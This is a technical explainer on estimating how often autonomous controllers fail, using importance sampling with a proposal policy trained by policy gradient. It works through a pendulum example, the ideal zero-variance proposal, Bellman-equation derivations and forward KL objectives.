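# Learning an importance-sampling policy by policy gradient to estimate how often autonomous controllers fail

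## Why rare failures are hard to count, and what importance sampling does

Failure probability estimation is used in safety testing to estimate how often an autonomous system, such as a self-driving car or an aircraft's collision-avoidance software, will fail in use. Testers work mostly in simulation, because real crashes are too dangerous and expensive to collect. Simulating normal operation many times and counting the failures works poorly for a well-built system, because nearly every run ends safely. With importance sampling, a long-established statistical method, testers deliberately make failures common in the simulation, then correct the count to account for this change. It is hard to choose how to make failures common. Corso, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Rare Event Estimation*, left that choice to a policy, a separate piece of software that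 they trained with much the same gradient method that reinforcement learning uses for game-playing programs and robots.

### A pendulum that almost never falls

In the test case, a rod stands on a pivot, and a controller applies torque to keep it upright while random extra torques push it about. Each run lasts 20 time steps. At each step $t$, the simulation has a state $s_t$ (the time, the rod's angle and its speed of rotation) and receives a disturbance $x_t$, which here is the random torque. The controller and rod together are the system under test, which the tester never alters. A trajectory $\tau$ is the record of all states and disturbances in one run.

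To define a failure probability, the tester also needs a nominal distribution $p$ and a failure score $f(\tau)$. The nominal distribution describes how likely different disturbances are in real operation. For the pendulum, it is a bell curve centred on zero, so small torques are common and large ones rare. Testers build $p$ from field data or expert judgement, and any failure rate they compute is a rate under that $p$, which may be inaccurate. The failure score measures how close a run came to failing. For the pendulum, it could be the rod's largest angle from vertical. A run counts as a failure when its score exceeds a threshold $\gamma$.

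The failure probability is then

$$\mu = \mathbb{E}_{p}\big[\mathbb{1}\{f(\tau) > \gamma\}\big],$$

where $\mathbb{E}_p$ means the average over runs drawn from $p$, and the indicator $\mathbb{1}\{\cdot\}$ equals 1 for a failing run and 0 for a safe one. Corso and colleagues put $\mu$ at about $2\times10^{-5}$ for the pendulum, or two falls in 100,000 runs. The rod can fall to the left or to the right, and distinct ways of failing like these are failure modes.

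### What counting costs

Plain Monte Carlo estimation draws $N$ independent runs from $p$ and reports the fraction that failed:

$$\hat\mu_{\text{MC}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}\{f(\tau_i) > \gamma\}.$$

Each run is a toss of a very biased coin that comes up "failure" with probability $\mu$, and the variance of one such toss is $\mu(1-\mu)$. Averaging $N$ independent tosses divides the variance by $N$, so the standard deviation of the estimate is $\sqrt{\mu(1-\mu)/N}$. On its own that number means little for a rare event. An error of $10^{-5}$ is nothing if the true value is one half, and it is half the answer for the pendulum. Dividing by $\mu$ gives the relative standard deviation:

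$$\frac{\text{sd}(\hat\mu_{\text{MC}})}{\mu} = \sqrt{\frac{1-\mu}{\mu N}} \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{\mu N}}.$$

The tester can expect to see $\mu N$ failures in $N$ runs, and the precision of the estimate depends almost entirely on that number. A relative standard deviation of 10% requires about 100 failures. In general, a relative standard deviation of $\varepsilon$ requires $N = (1-\mu)/(\mu\varepsilon^2)$ runs.

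With $\mu = 2\times10^{-5}$, 50,000 runs yield about one failure on average. About 37% of such batches would contain no failures, and the tester would report a probability of zero. Another 37% would contain exactly one and give the right answer by luck. The remaining batches, roughly a quarter, would overstate the rate by a factor of two or more. Reducing the uncertainty to 10% takes 5 million runs. Corso and colleagues used that many to obtain their reference value, so even the "true" rate in their experiment is uncertain by about 10%.

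The pendulum is an easy case. At $\mu = 10^{-9}$, a level considered possible in safety-critical work, the same precision takes about $10^{11}$ runs. *High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation* (2026) gives a simple form of the rule, that estimating a probability near $10^{-r}$ with a 10% error requires $10^{r+2}$ samples.

In *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026) tested real self-driving truck software in simulation. Another vehicle cut in front of the truck while random noise distorted the truck's estimate of that vehicle's position. They ran 2,000 Monte Carlo simulations, which took just over 26 hours, and saw no collision. At 95% confidence, this result shows only that the collision probability is below roughly 1.5 in 1,000. At their average of 47 seconds per run, $10^{11}$ runs would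 take one machine about 150,000 years. At the $1.20 an hour they paid for computing, those runs would cost around $1.6 billion, even if they were split across many machines to save time.

### Finding failures is a different job

Warner and colleagues did find collisions when they searched for them with two methods. The first, adaptive stress testing, uses reinforcement learning to train an adversary that picks the sensor noise. The adversary is rewarded for causing a collision and for using likely noise. The second, diffusion-based failure sampling, repeatedly retrains a generative model on the most dangerous noise sequences found so far. They trained each method with 1,000 runs, then evaluated both on 300 new runs. Adaptive stress testing produced collisions in 94.6% of the new runs, and diffusion-based sampling in 3.1%.

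Neither figure is a crash rate for the truck. The 94.6% applies under noise that the adversary had learned to inject, and such noise may be extremely improbable on a road. It therefore helps to distinguish three tasks, which *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) defines separately. Falsification means finding any sequence of disturbances that makes the system fail. Most-likely failure analysis means finding the failing sequence with the highest probability under $p$. Failure probability estimation means adding up the probabilities of all failing sequences to get $\mu$.

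A search that is good at finding failures can be bad at estimating how probable they are. Suppose a search on the pendulum finds only falls to the left. One fall is enough to show that the controller can fail, but an estimate of $\mu$ based only on those falls would miss about half of the failure probability. Finding the most likely failure isn't enough either, because many less likely failure sequences can have a higher total probability. In the truck tests, adaptive stress testing tended to settle on a single pattern of failure, and its collisions were much less probable under $p$ than those from diffusion-based sampling, even though it was rewarded for likely noise. A Stanford AI Lab blog post lists optimisation, path planning and reinforcement learning as methods for finding failures, and importance sampling as a method for estimating their probability.

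### Sampling from the wrong distribution and correcting for it

Importance sampling starts, as a search does, by steering the simulation towards failure. The difference is that the tester keeps account of how hard the steering was. Runs come from a proposal distribution $q$ in place of $p$, and each one receives an importance weight

$$w(\tau) = \frac{p(\tau)}{q(\tau)},$$

the probability of the run under real conditions divided by its probability under the proposal. (For continuous quantities such as torque, read "probability density".) The estimate is the average of the weighted failures, with safe runs counting as zero. The tester adds up the weights of the failing runs and divides by the number of all runs:

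$$\hat\mu_{\text{IS}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i\,:\,f(\tau_i) > \gamma} w(\tau_i), \qquad \tau_1,\dots,\tau_N \sim q.$$

In a toy example, the rod falls exactly when one strong gust arrives, and real conditions produce the gust once in 1,000 runs. The tester picks a proposal that produces it in half of all runs, so each fall has weight $0.001/0.5 = 0.002$. A thousand runs produce about 500 falls, whose weights sum to about 1. Dividing by 1,000 gives about 0.001, the true failure rate. The relative standard deviation of this estimate is about 3%, compared with 100% for plain counting over the same number of runs.

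The estimate is correct on average if $q$ can produce every failure that $p$ can, but a poorly chosen proposal can still make any single estimate unreliable. Owen (2018), in the lecture slides *Monte Carlo*, gives the example of a software project with ten tasks of random duration. The project takes about 18 days on average, and the aim is to estimate the chance that it takes more than 70. Owen first made every task four times longer on average. Long projects became common, but one of the 10,000 simulated projects carried 43% of the total weight, so the estimate depended largely on a single observation. Owen then lengthened only the four tasks on the critical path, where any delay holds up the whole project. With 200,000 runs, this gave a probability of $3.2\times10^{-5}$ with a standard error of about 1%, and a variance about 1,200 times lower than that of plain counting. Lengthening the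 other six tasks had made the weights more variable while doing little to delay the project, which is why a good proposal changes only what makes failure more likely.

### The ideal proposal

How good could a proposal be? Following Owen, the variance of the importance-sampling estimate is $\sigma_q^2/N$, with

$$\sigma_q^2 = \int \frac{\big(\mathbb{1}\{f(\tau)>\gamma\}\,p(\tau) - \mu\,q(\tau)\big)^2}{q(\tau)}\,d\tau .$$

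The denominator is where the danger lies. If $q$ is tiny at some failing run that $p$ makes reasonably likely, the fraction is enormous there, and the variance can even be infinite. The numerator is more encouraging, because one choice of $q$ makes it zero everywhere:

$$q^*(\tau) = \frac{\mathbb{1}\{f(\tau)>\gamma\}\,p(\tau)}{\mu}.$$

This ideal proposal is the nominal distribution restricted to failing runs, which occur in the same proportions as in real operation. Any run drawn from it has weight $p(\tau)/q^*(\tau) = \mu$, so every sample returns exactly $\mu$ and a single run would be enough to estimate it with no variance. In the toy case, the gust occurs in every run under $q^*$, and every fall has weight 0.001.

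To calculate $q^*(\tau)$, a tester must divide by $\mu$, which is the unknown. They must also know in advance which of the countless possible torque sequences end in a fall, and with a black-box simulator the only way to find out is to run them. Owen calls the proposal $q^*$ "perfect, but unattainable". A tester can still approximate it by choosing a flexible family of proposals $q_\theta$ and tuning its parameters $\theta$ until $q_\theta$ is close to $q^*$.

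### Measuring the distance to the ideal

"Close" needs a definition. The usual choice in this line of work is the forward Kullback–Leibler divergence:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(q^* \,\|\, q_\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{q^*}\!\left[\log\frac{q^*(\tau)}{q_\theta(\tau)}\right].$$

To compute this divergence, we take failing runs in the proportions in which they really occur, calculate how many times likelier each is under $q^*$ than under $q_\theta$, and average the logarithms of these ratios. The result is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions agree. "Forward" means that the target $q^*$ is the first argument, so the average is over the target's runs. If $q_\theta$ pushes the rod only to the left, falls to the right still make up half of the runs in the average, each with a huge ratio, so the divergence is large. Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer (2024), in *Failure Probability Estimation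 for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals*, prefer the forward order because it favours proposals that cover all the failures.

Owen cites a 2015 result by Chatterjee and Diaconis that the number of samples importance sampling needs, and so its computing time, grows roughly like the exponential of the divergence between the target and the proposal. Plain Monte Carlo, which uses $p$ itself as the proposal, fits this result. Every failing run is $1/\mu$ times likelier under $q^*$ than under $p$, so the divergence is $\log(1/\mu)$, or about 10.8 for the pendulum and 20.7 at $\mu = 10^{-9}$. Its exponential is $1/\mu$, the same growth as in the counting formula. Under this scaling, reducing the divergence by 2.3 cuts the runs needed by a factor of about ten. The result is only a guide to scaling, because the constant in the theorem's guarantee at 95%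 confidence is above $10^{12}$, too large to be useful for planning a test.

### Policies and the score-function identity

In reinforcement learning, a policy assigns to each state a probability distribution over actions. The proposal policy $q_\theta(x_t \mid s_t)$ is a policy whose actions are disturbances, and $\theta$ usually stands for the weights of a neural network. Because these probabilities depend on the state, the policy can interfere only where it helps. In Delecki and colleagues' version of the pendulum, the learned proposal pushes the rod further in whichever direction it already leans, which no fixed schedule of torques could do.

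Training means nudging $\theta$ so that some average over runs improves. Write $g(\tau)$ for the outcome of a run, for instance 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. The tester needs the gradient of $\mathbb{E}_{q_\theta}[g(\tau)]$, the direction in which to change $\theta$ so that the average rises fastest. The awkward part is that $\theta$ sits inside the distribution that generates the runs, and a black-box simulator supplies no derivatives. Mohamed, Rosca and colleagues (2019), in *Monte Carlo Gradient Estimation in Machine Learning*, set out the standard way round this:

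$$\nabla_\theta \mathbb{E}_{q_\theta}[g(\tau)] = \int g(\tau)\,\nabla_\theta q_\theta(\tau)\,d\tau = \int q_\theta(\tau)\,g(\tau)\,\nabla_\theta \log q_\theta(\tau)\,d\tau = \mathbb{E}_{q_\theta}\big[g(\tau)\,\nabla_\theta \log q_\theta(\tau)\big].$$

The first step moves the derivative inside the integral. The next uses the derivative of a logarithm, $\nabla \log q = \nabla q / q$, to bring back a factor of $q_\theta$. This makes the integral an average over runs again, which a tester can estimate by running the simulator. The result is called the "score-function identity" because statisticians call $\nabla_\theta \log q_\theta$ the score. The resulting estimator is also known as "REINFORCE" or "the likelihood-ratio method". Policy-gradient methods in reinforcement learning are based on this identity.

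The score is the direction to change $\theta$ to make a given run more likely, so the identity amounts to making each run more likely in proportion to how well it turned out. For a single torque $x$ drawn from a normal distribution with mean $\theta$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the score is $(x-\theta)/\sigma^2$, which is positive for torques above the mean. If only strong positive torques topple the rod, the failing samples all increase $\theta$. Over a whole run, the score is the sum of $\nabla_\theta \log q_\theta(x_t \mid s_t)$ over all time steps. The simulator's dynamics drop out because they do not depend on $\theta$.

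Moving the derivative inside the integral works for smooth distributions such as the bell curve, but it fails when $\theta$ sets the range of possible values. Mohamed and colleagues give the example of a number drawn uniformly between 0 and $\theta$. Its average rises at a rate of $+\tfrac12$ as $\theta$ grows, but the estimator returns $-\tfrac12$. A proposal that learned its torque limits this way would have the same problem.

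The other condition is that $g$ must not contain $\theta$. If it does, the gradient has another term, the average of $\nabla_\theta g$. This term is easy to overlook when $g$ includes the importance weight $p(\tau)/q_\theta(\tau)$, which has $\theta$ in its denominator. The average of the weighted failures equals $\mu$ for every valid $\theta$, so its gradient is zero, but the identity without the extra term generally gives a nonzero value.

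Even when both conditions hold, the estimate can be very noisy. *Extending Pathwise Gradients to Discrete Random Variables via Finite-Order Relaxation* (2026) notes this of score-function estimators in general. Rare failures make the problem worse because, if $g$ is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, a batch without failures gives a gradient estimate of exactly zero. Corso and colleagues used 200 runs per update on the pendulum. If those runs were drawn from the nominal distribution, 99.6% of batches would contain no fall, and a proposal policy that started out equal to $p$ would need about 250 updates, on average, to get its first batch with a fall.

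## Setting up the simulator and working out the ideal proposal

Before training a proposal policy, the tester has to recast the safety test as a Markov decision process (MDP), the standard format in reinforcement learning for a series of choices. In an MDP, an agent observes a state, picks an action and receives a reward. A transition function gives the probabilities of the next state, which depend only on the current state and action (the Markov property). The controller would normally be the agent, but in the adversarial MDP of Corso and colleagues, the agent's actions are the disturbances and the reward measures how close the run came to failure. The controller becomes part of the transition function, along with the physics, because its reactions help determine the next state.

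The paper's example is a 2018 test of a self-driving car by Koren and colleagues. The actions set a pedestrian's movements and the noise in the car's sensors. The transition function combined the driving simulator with the car's own decisions, and the reward came when the car hit the pedestrian.

### Choosing the disturbances and their probabilities

In the formulation of Delecki and colleagues, a single disturbance can have components that affect what the controller observes, which action it chooses (if it chooses partly at random), and the motion that follows. For example, a radar error affects the observation, and a gust of wind affects the motion.

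Giving the proposal control of every random input makes it hard to train, because the policy has to set many inputs at once. In early trials by Corso and colleagues, their methods failed when the disturbance had many dimensions. Corso, Lee and Kochenderfer (2020) had the same difficulty in an earlier driving study, *Scalable Autonomous Vehicle Safety Validation through Dynamic Programming and Scene Decomposition*, with only four other cars. Each car had seven possible disturbances, which makes $7^4 = 2{,}401$ combinations per time step. Letting only one car deviate at a time cut the number to 28, but the simulation could then no longer produce a crash in which two drivers misbehave at the same moment.

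The tester must also give each disturbance a nominal probability. In the same driving study, another car behaves normally at a given step with probability 0.976. It speeds up or slows down moderately with probability 0.01 each. Hard acceleration, hard braking, switching the turn signal and changing whether it will turn each have probability 0.001. Corso and colleagues had no traffic data and chose these numbers for simplicity, but said that real driving data should determine them.

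These probabilities are meaningful only for a given time step, which here is 0.18 seconds. At 0.01 per step, a driver brakes moderately about once every 18 seconds, and at 0.001 the turn signal switches for no reason about once every three minutes. Halving the step without changing the probabilities would double the rate of every disturbance and so change the failure rate.

Treating the steps as independent is another modelling choice. Real gusts last, so a strong gust at one step makes a strong gust at the next more likely. Lipkis and Agogino (2023), in *Discovery and Analysis of Rare High-Impact Failure Modes Using Adversarial RL-Informed Sampling*, tested an autonomous aircraft landing in gusty wind and warn that neglecting even a small correlation between steps can make a real failure mode impossible to discover. Importance sampling cannot correct an error in $p$, so $p$ itself has to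 include the correlation. The usual way is to store the previous gust in the state $s_t$, so that $p(x_t \mid s_t)$ can depend on it.

### Defining failure and ending the run

For collisions, the usual failure score is based on miss distance, the closest that two vehicles came to each other. Since $f$ should rise with danger, the tester takes the negative of this distance. More complicated requirements call for a formal language. The survey by Corso and colleagues gives the example of two aircraft that must never be within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically at the same time. With horizontal separation $d_h$ and vertical separation $d_v$, the safety margin of a run is

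$$\rho = \min_t\, \max(d_h - 500,\; d_v - 100).$$

The maximum is there because either kind of separation is enough for safety, and the minimum picks out the worst moment of the flight. If the aircraft are 450 feet apart horizontally and 300 vertically at that moment, the margin is 200. A negative margin means a violation, so the tester can set $f = -\rho$ and $\gamma = 0$. $\rho$ is called temporal-logic robustness. According to the survey, variables with large values can dominate it. Horizontal separations are often thousands of feet, so it may help to rescale the two terms.

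Two scores that classify the same runs as failures give the same $\mu$, but one can guide training much better than the other, because a score that only separates failures from safe runs is the same for a near miss as for any other safe run.

The horizon, the number of steps $T$ in a run, affects $\mu$. The pendulum's 20 steps last 0.05 seconds each, so its failure probability of $2\times10^{-5}$ is the chance of a fall within one second. If each second were an independent run, the rod would have about a 7% chance of falling within an hour. A failure probability is therefore of little use for judging safety unless the horizon is also given. Lipkis and Agogino make failure states absorbing, meaning that a failed run stays failed, so that failures before the last step are counted.

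The state also has to contain everything that determines whether the run will fail. With a fixed horizon, this includes the time, because a rod leaning badly with one step left is safer than the same rod with ten steps left. If failure depends on a running total, such as accumulated damage, the state must include that total.

### Why the simulator's dynamics cancel

The tester cannot directly calculate either of the probabilities in the importance weight, $p(\tau)$ or $q_\theta(\tau)$. Each contains the transition probabilities $P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, x_t)$, and for a driving simulator with a neural network at the wheel nobody can write these down. Under nominal conditions, the probability of a run is

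$$p(\tau) = P(s_1)\prod_{t=1}^{T} p(x_t \mid s_t)\,P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, x_t).$$

The proposal replaces only the disturbance probabilities:

$$q_\theta(\tau) = P(s_1)\prod_{t=1}^{T} q_\theta(x_t \mid s_t)\,P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, x_t).$$

When the tester divides one by the other, the starting-state and transition probabilities cancel:

$$w(\tau) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \frac{p(x_t \mid s_t)}{q_\theta(x_t \mid s_t)}.$$

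Delecki and colleagues show that the same cancellation removes the sensor model and any random choices by the controller. This works only if everything except the disturbances behaves identically under both distributions. If a tester also picks unusually dangerous starting positions, the weight has to include the ratio of those positions' probabilities under the two distributions.

At each step, the tester's software must therefore read the state, set the disturbance, and calculate the probability of that disturbance under both $p$ and $q_\theta$. In practice it adds the logarithms of the probability ratios, since a product of many small ratios can become too small for a computer to store.

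One version of the pendulum has five possible torques, $-1$, $-0.25$, $0$, $0.25$ and $1$, with nominal probabilities of about 0.016, 0.30, 0.37, 0.30 and 0.016. If a proposal raises the probability of the $+1$ torque to 0.32 and scales the others down by the same factor, each $+1$ torque multiplies the weight by $0.016/0.32 = 0.05$, and every other torque multiplies it by $0.984/0.68 \approx 1.45$. These factors compound, so weights tend to vary more in longer runs.

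Some simulators do not let the tester read the state, but the policy can use the history of the run instead. The survey by Corso and colleagues describes doing this with a recurrent neural network, which has an internal memory and takes the starting state and the previous disturbances as input. The weight formula still holds, with the history in place of $s_t$ in $q_\theta$, as long as the tester can still evaluate $p$. Other simulators generate their noise internally and let the tester choose only the seed of the random-number generator. Lipkis and Agogino point out that a tree search can find failures by trying sequences of seeds. A proposal policy would gain little from choosing seeds, because neighbouring seeds produce unrelated disturbances and the network has no pattern to learn, so exposing the noise itself is worth the engineering effort.

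### The ideal proposal, one step at a time

The ideal proposal $q^*$, the nominal distribution restricted to failing runs, describes whole runs, while a policy has to choose each disturbance before it knows how the run will end. To turn $q^*$ into a policy, assume for now that the disturbances account for all the randomness, so that $s_t$ and $x_t$ together determine the next state. Let $v(s)$ be the probability that a run now in state $s$ will end in failure under nominal conditions:

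$$v(s) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the run has failed,}\\ 0 & \text{if the run has ended safely,}\\ \sum_x p(x \mid s)\,v(s'_x) & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

where $s'_x$ is the state that follows disturbance $x$. This is a Bellman equation, which computes the value of a state from the values of the states that can come next. For continuous disturbances, an integral replaces the sum.

Now consider only the runs that pass through $s$ and go on to fail. How often is $x$ their next disturbance? By Bayes' rule, the answer is

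$$q^*(x \mid s) = \frac{p(x \mid s)\,v(s'_x)}{v(s)}.$$

The ideal policy thus multiplies each disturbance's nominal probability by the factor by which that disturbance would change the chance of failure. It never picks a disturbance after which failure is impossible. When all disturbances leave the same chance of failure, it equals the nominal distribution $p$.

Corso and colleagues prove that running this policy reproduces the distribution over failing runs. The weight shows why. Each step contributes $p(x_t \mid s_t)/q^*(x_t \mid s_t) = v(s_t)/v(s_{t+1})$, and when these fractions multiply, every intermediate $v$ cancels:

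$$w(\tau) = \frac{v(s_1)}{v(s_2)}\cdot\frac{v(s_2)}{v(s_3)}\cdots\frac{v(s_T)}{v(s_{T+1})} = \frac{v(s_1)}{v(s_{T+1})} = \frac{\mu}{1}.$$

The last step holds because the run starts in a fixed state, where $v = \mu$ by definition, and ends in failure, where $v = 1$. If the tester instead draws starting states from their nominal distribution, each run returns $v(s_1)$ for its own starting state, so some variance remains.

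Like $q^*$, this formula depends on the unknown $\mu$, but an approximation of $v$ is still useful. The policy depends only on the relative sizes of $v$ after different disturbances, so multiplying $v$ by the same factor everywhere leaves the proposal unchanged. Other errors make the weights uneven, but they do not bias the estimate of $\mu$ as long as the proposal can still produce every failure, because the weights are computed from the policy's actual probabilities of drawing its disturbances.

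### A worked example with three pushes

Suppose a run has three steps, a push arrives at each with probability 0.1, and the rod falls if it receives two or more pushes. Three sequences contain exactly two pushes and one contains three, so

$$\mu = 3(0.1^2 \times 0.9) + 0.1^3 = 0.028.$$

The state is the number of steps left and the number of pushes so far. After a push at the first step, the rod falls if there is another push in either of the two remaining steps, so $v = 1 - 0.9^2 = 0.19$. After a quiet first step, the rod falls only if there is a push in both remaining steps, so $v = 0.1^2 = 0.01$. Combining these values with the Bellman equation gives the same total as before, $0.1 \times 0.19 + 0.9 \times 0.01 = 0.028$.

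The ideal probability of a push at the first step is therefore

$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.19}{0.028} \approx 0.679.$$

If the policy pushes at the first step, it pushes again at the second with probability $0.1 \times 1/0.19 \approx 0.526$. If it doesn't push at the first step, it must push at the second, because otherwise the rod can no longer fall. At the third step, it pushes with certainty if there has been one push so far. If there have been two, it returns to the nominal probability of 0.1, since the run has already failed.

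For comparison, a proposal could ignore the state and use the same push probability at every step. Minimising the forward divergence from $q^*$ sets this probability to the average fraction of steps with a push in failing runs. Of these runs, 27 in 28 have two pushes and 1 in 28 has three, which gives $(2 + 1/28)/3 \approx 0.679$. This equals the ideal first-step probability because, in this example, a failing run is equally likely to have a push at each step.

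| Run | Probability under $p$ | Probability under ideal | Weight under ideal | Probability under fixed 0.679 | Weight under fixed 0.679 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| push, push, push | 0.001 | 0.036 | 0.028 | 0.312 | 0.0032 |
| push, push, quiet | 0.009 | 0.321 | 0.028 | 0.148 | 0.0608 |
| push, quiet, push | 0.009 | 0.321 | 0.028 | 0.148 | 0.0608 |
| quiet, push, push | 0.009 | 0.321 | 0.028 | 0.148 | 0.0608 |
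| any safe run | 0.972 | 0 | – | 0.244 | – |

Every failing run has weight 0.028 under the ideal policy. Under the fixed proposal, the variance of a single run's result, divided by $\mu^2$, is

$$\frac{1}{0.028^2}\left(\frac{3 \times 0.009^2}{0.148} + \frac{0.001^2}{0.312}\right) - 1 \approx 1.10.$$

The relative variance of a single run is $0.972/0.028 \approx 34.7$ for plain Monte Carlo. Reaching a relative standard deviation of 10% therefore takes about 3,470 runs with Monte Carlo, 110 with the fixed proposal and one with the ideal proposal. Choosing the fixed probability to minimise variance directly gives about 0.667, but the relative variance is still 1.10 to two decimals.

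The fixed proposal loses efficiency because its push probability stays the same whatever happens during a run. About a quarter of its runs end safely because it doesn't guarantee a push when failure requires one. It also keeps pushing a rod that has already fallen, so runs with three pushes make up 41% of its failures, compared with 3.6% of real ones. We can partly fix this by no longer multiplying the weight once a run has failed, because later disturbances cannot change the outcome and their ratios average to one. In this example, that lowers the relative variance from 1.10 to 0.67 with no change to the push probability. Lipkis and Agogino's published algorithm keeps drawing and weighting disturbances to the end of the horizon after a failure, so the same change could reduce its variance too.

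### Randomness that the tester does not control

The ideal policy has zero variance only because the disturbances fully determine whether the rod falls. Suppose instead that two pushes topple the rod only half the time, depending on friction that the simulator samples separately from the policy. The true failure probability drops to 0.014. The best policy is unchanged, and every run it generates contains at least two pushes and has weight 0.028. Half of these runs return 0.028 and the rest return zero, so the relative variance is 1, and no choice of pushes can reduce it. If only one in ten of these runs ended in a fall, the relative variance would be 9.

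For a one-step test, let $F(x)$ be the probability that disturbance $x$ leads to failure. The variance of a single run's result then has two parts:

$$\operatorname{Var}_q\big[w(x)F(x)\big] + \mathbb{E}_q\big[w(x)^2\,F(x)\,(1-F(x))\big].$$

A well-chosen proposal can eliminate the first part of the variance. The second part comes from chance after the disturbance, and it stays positive if some disturbance can cause failure but doesn't always do so. In the extreme case, $F(x)$ equals $\mu$ for every disturbance, and even the best proposal does no better than Monte Carlo. Corso and colleagues note that variance generally falls as the disturbances have more influence over the transitions.

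The full ideal $q^*$ still exists in such cases, but to sample from it the tester would have to choose the friction too. The best available proposal depends on the criterion. Matching the proportions of disturbances among real failures means sampling $x$ in proportion to $p(x)F(x)$. The least variance comes from a different rule, which the survey by Corso and colleagues credits to Uesato and colleagues (2019):

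$$q(x) \propto p(x)\sqrt{F(x)}.$$

For example, suppose that a mild gust has probability 0.1 and causes a crash 1% of the time, while a violent gust has probability 0.001 and always causes one. Each contributes 0.001 to the failure probability, so $\mu = 0.002$. Sampling them equally often, to match their equal shares of real crashes, gives a relative variance of 49.5. The square-root rule samples the mild gust ten times as often as the violent one and lowers the relative variance to about 29. The mild gust needs more runs because its outcome varies by chance, whereas the violent gust always causes a crash, so repeating it adds no new information.

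With several steps, the tester can work backwards from the end of the run. Let $M(s)$ be the smallest achievable average of the squared weighted result from state $s$ onwards, with $M = 1$ after a failure and $M = 0$ after a safe ending. The best policy samples $x$ in proportion to $p(x \mid s)\sqrt{\mathbb{E}[M(s') \mid s, x]}$, and

$$M(s) = \Big(\sum_x p(x \mid s)\sqrt{\mathbb{E}[M(s') \mid s, x]}\Big)^2.$$

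If the transitions are deterministic, $M(s) = v(s)^2$, the square root returns $v(s')$, and the policy is the earlier ideal.

It is often better to remove the hidden randomness by making it another disturbance. Lipkis and Agogino assume that the tester can do this, or that the system under test has no randomness of its own. Fixing the hidden seed at one value for all runs is no substitute, because it gives the failure rate for that seed alone. Each added disturbance gives the policy more to learn, so a sensible compromise is to control the inputs that most affect failure and accept some variance from the rest.

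### Earlier versions of the idea

The state-dependent ideal came before its use in testing autonomous systems. Researchers studying rare events in Markov chains, such as overflowing queues, used to choose one altered distribution in advance and keep it for the whole simulation. Others then found simple cases where this works very badly. In *Dynamic Importance Sampling for Uniformly Recurrent Markov Chains*, Dupuis and Wang (2005) let the altered distribution depend on the simulation so far. They compare the fixed approach to open-loop control and their own to feedback control. By minimising the estimator's average square with dynamic programming, which works backwards as above, they proved that feedback schemes can achieve the best possible rate of improvement as events become rarer.

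Ridder (2018), in *Asymptotic optimality of the cross-entropy method for Markov chain problems*, shows that among all proposals that keep the process a Markov chain, the one with the smallest forward divergence from $q^*$ is the zero-variance proposal, which multiplies the nominal transition probability by $v(s')/v(s)$. Ridder tested an estimated version on a queue where service is 25% faster than arrivals, to estimate the probability that the queue reaches length $n$ before it empties. At $n = 250$, this probability is roughly $10^{-25}$. After ten rounds of adjustment, estimates from 1,000 runs kept a bounded relative error as $n$ grew. The queue is an unusually easy case, because its state is one whole number and the proposal needs only a short table of probabilities.

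According to the survey by Corso and colleagues, the approach was first used in safety testing by Chryssanthacopoulos, Kochenderfer and Williams (2010), who estimated the probability of conflicts between aircraft with dynamic programming. Corso and colleagues later applied it to a self-driving car turning left at a T-junction. They divided each car's position and speed into 15 values each, which, with two lanes and a turn signal, gave 900 states per car. Two cars have 810,000 joint states, few enough for a computer to solve for $v$. The resulting policy caused collisions in 16.7% of runs, compared with 0.8% under nominal conditions.

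Five cars would have about $6\times10^{14}$ joint states, so the researchers instead solved four two-car problems, each pairing the tested car with one of the others, and trained a neural network to combine the answers. The resulting policy raised collisions from 0.11% of runs to 22.2%. A policy that ignored the state, tuned with the cross-entropy method (repeatedly refitting a proposal to the failures it finds), reached 0.27%.

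These results concern finding failures, as the study left estimating their probability to future work. They also fall short of the ideal, since an exact solution would produce a collision in every run from any start where one is possible. Corso (2021) likewise reports in the thesis *Algorithms for black-box safety validation* that using the state makes sampling more efficient but the size of the state space may limit the approach.

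Solving for $v$ directly usually also requires a simulator that can start from any chosen state, but many can only run from the beginning. Corso and colleagues designed their policy-gradient method for simulators with this limitation. It replaces the table of states with a neural network that outputs the disturbance probabilities directly and learns them from complete runs.

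## Choosing what the proposal policy is trained to minimise

A proposal policy is meant to give a low-variance estimate of the failure probability, so the obvious objective to minimise is that variance. Corso and colleagues instead minimise the forward divergence from the ideal proposal $q^*$. Searches for likely failures, such as adaptive stress testing, come close to minimising the reverse divergence, which swaps the two distributions. A policy flexible enough to represent $q^*$ would end up at or very near it under any of these objectives. Real policies don't match $q^*$, and the objective determines how they differ from it.

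Below, $I(\tau)$ is short for the failure indicator $\mathbb{1}\{f(\tau) > \gamma\}$.

### Forward divergence

The forward divergence splits into two averages over real failures:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(q^*\,\|\,q_\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{q^*}[\log q^*(\tau)] - \mathbb{E}_{q^*}[\log q_\theta(\tau)].$$

Only the last term contains $\theta$. Its gradient is an average over runs from $q^*$, which the tester cannot sample, but importance weights turn it into an average over runs from the current proposal. Substituting $q^* = I\,p/\mu$ and $p = w\,q_\theta$ gives

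$$\nabla_\theta D_{\text{KL}}(q^*\,\|\,q_\theta) = -\frac{1}{\mu}\,\mathbb{E}_{q_\theta}\big[I(\tau)\,w(\tau)\,\nabla_\theta\log q_\theta(\tau)\big].$$

The unknown $\mu$ only rescales the gradient, so the learning rate can absorb it. At each gradient step, the tester runs the current proposal, ignores the safe runs, and makes each failing run more likely in proportion to its weight. A failure that is common in reality but rare under the proposal has a large weight, so the update raises its probability strongly. This is why the objective encourages the proposal to cover every failure mode.

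If someone overlooks the $\theta$ inside the weight, applying the score-function identity to the weighted failures also gives the average on the right. This average is the correct direction for lowering the forward divergence, even though it is not the gradient of $\mu$.

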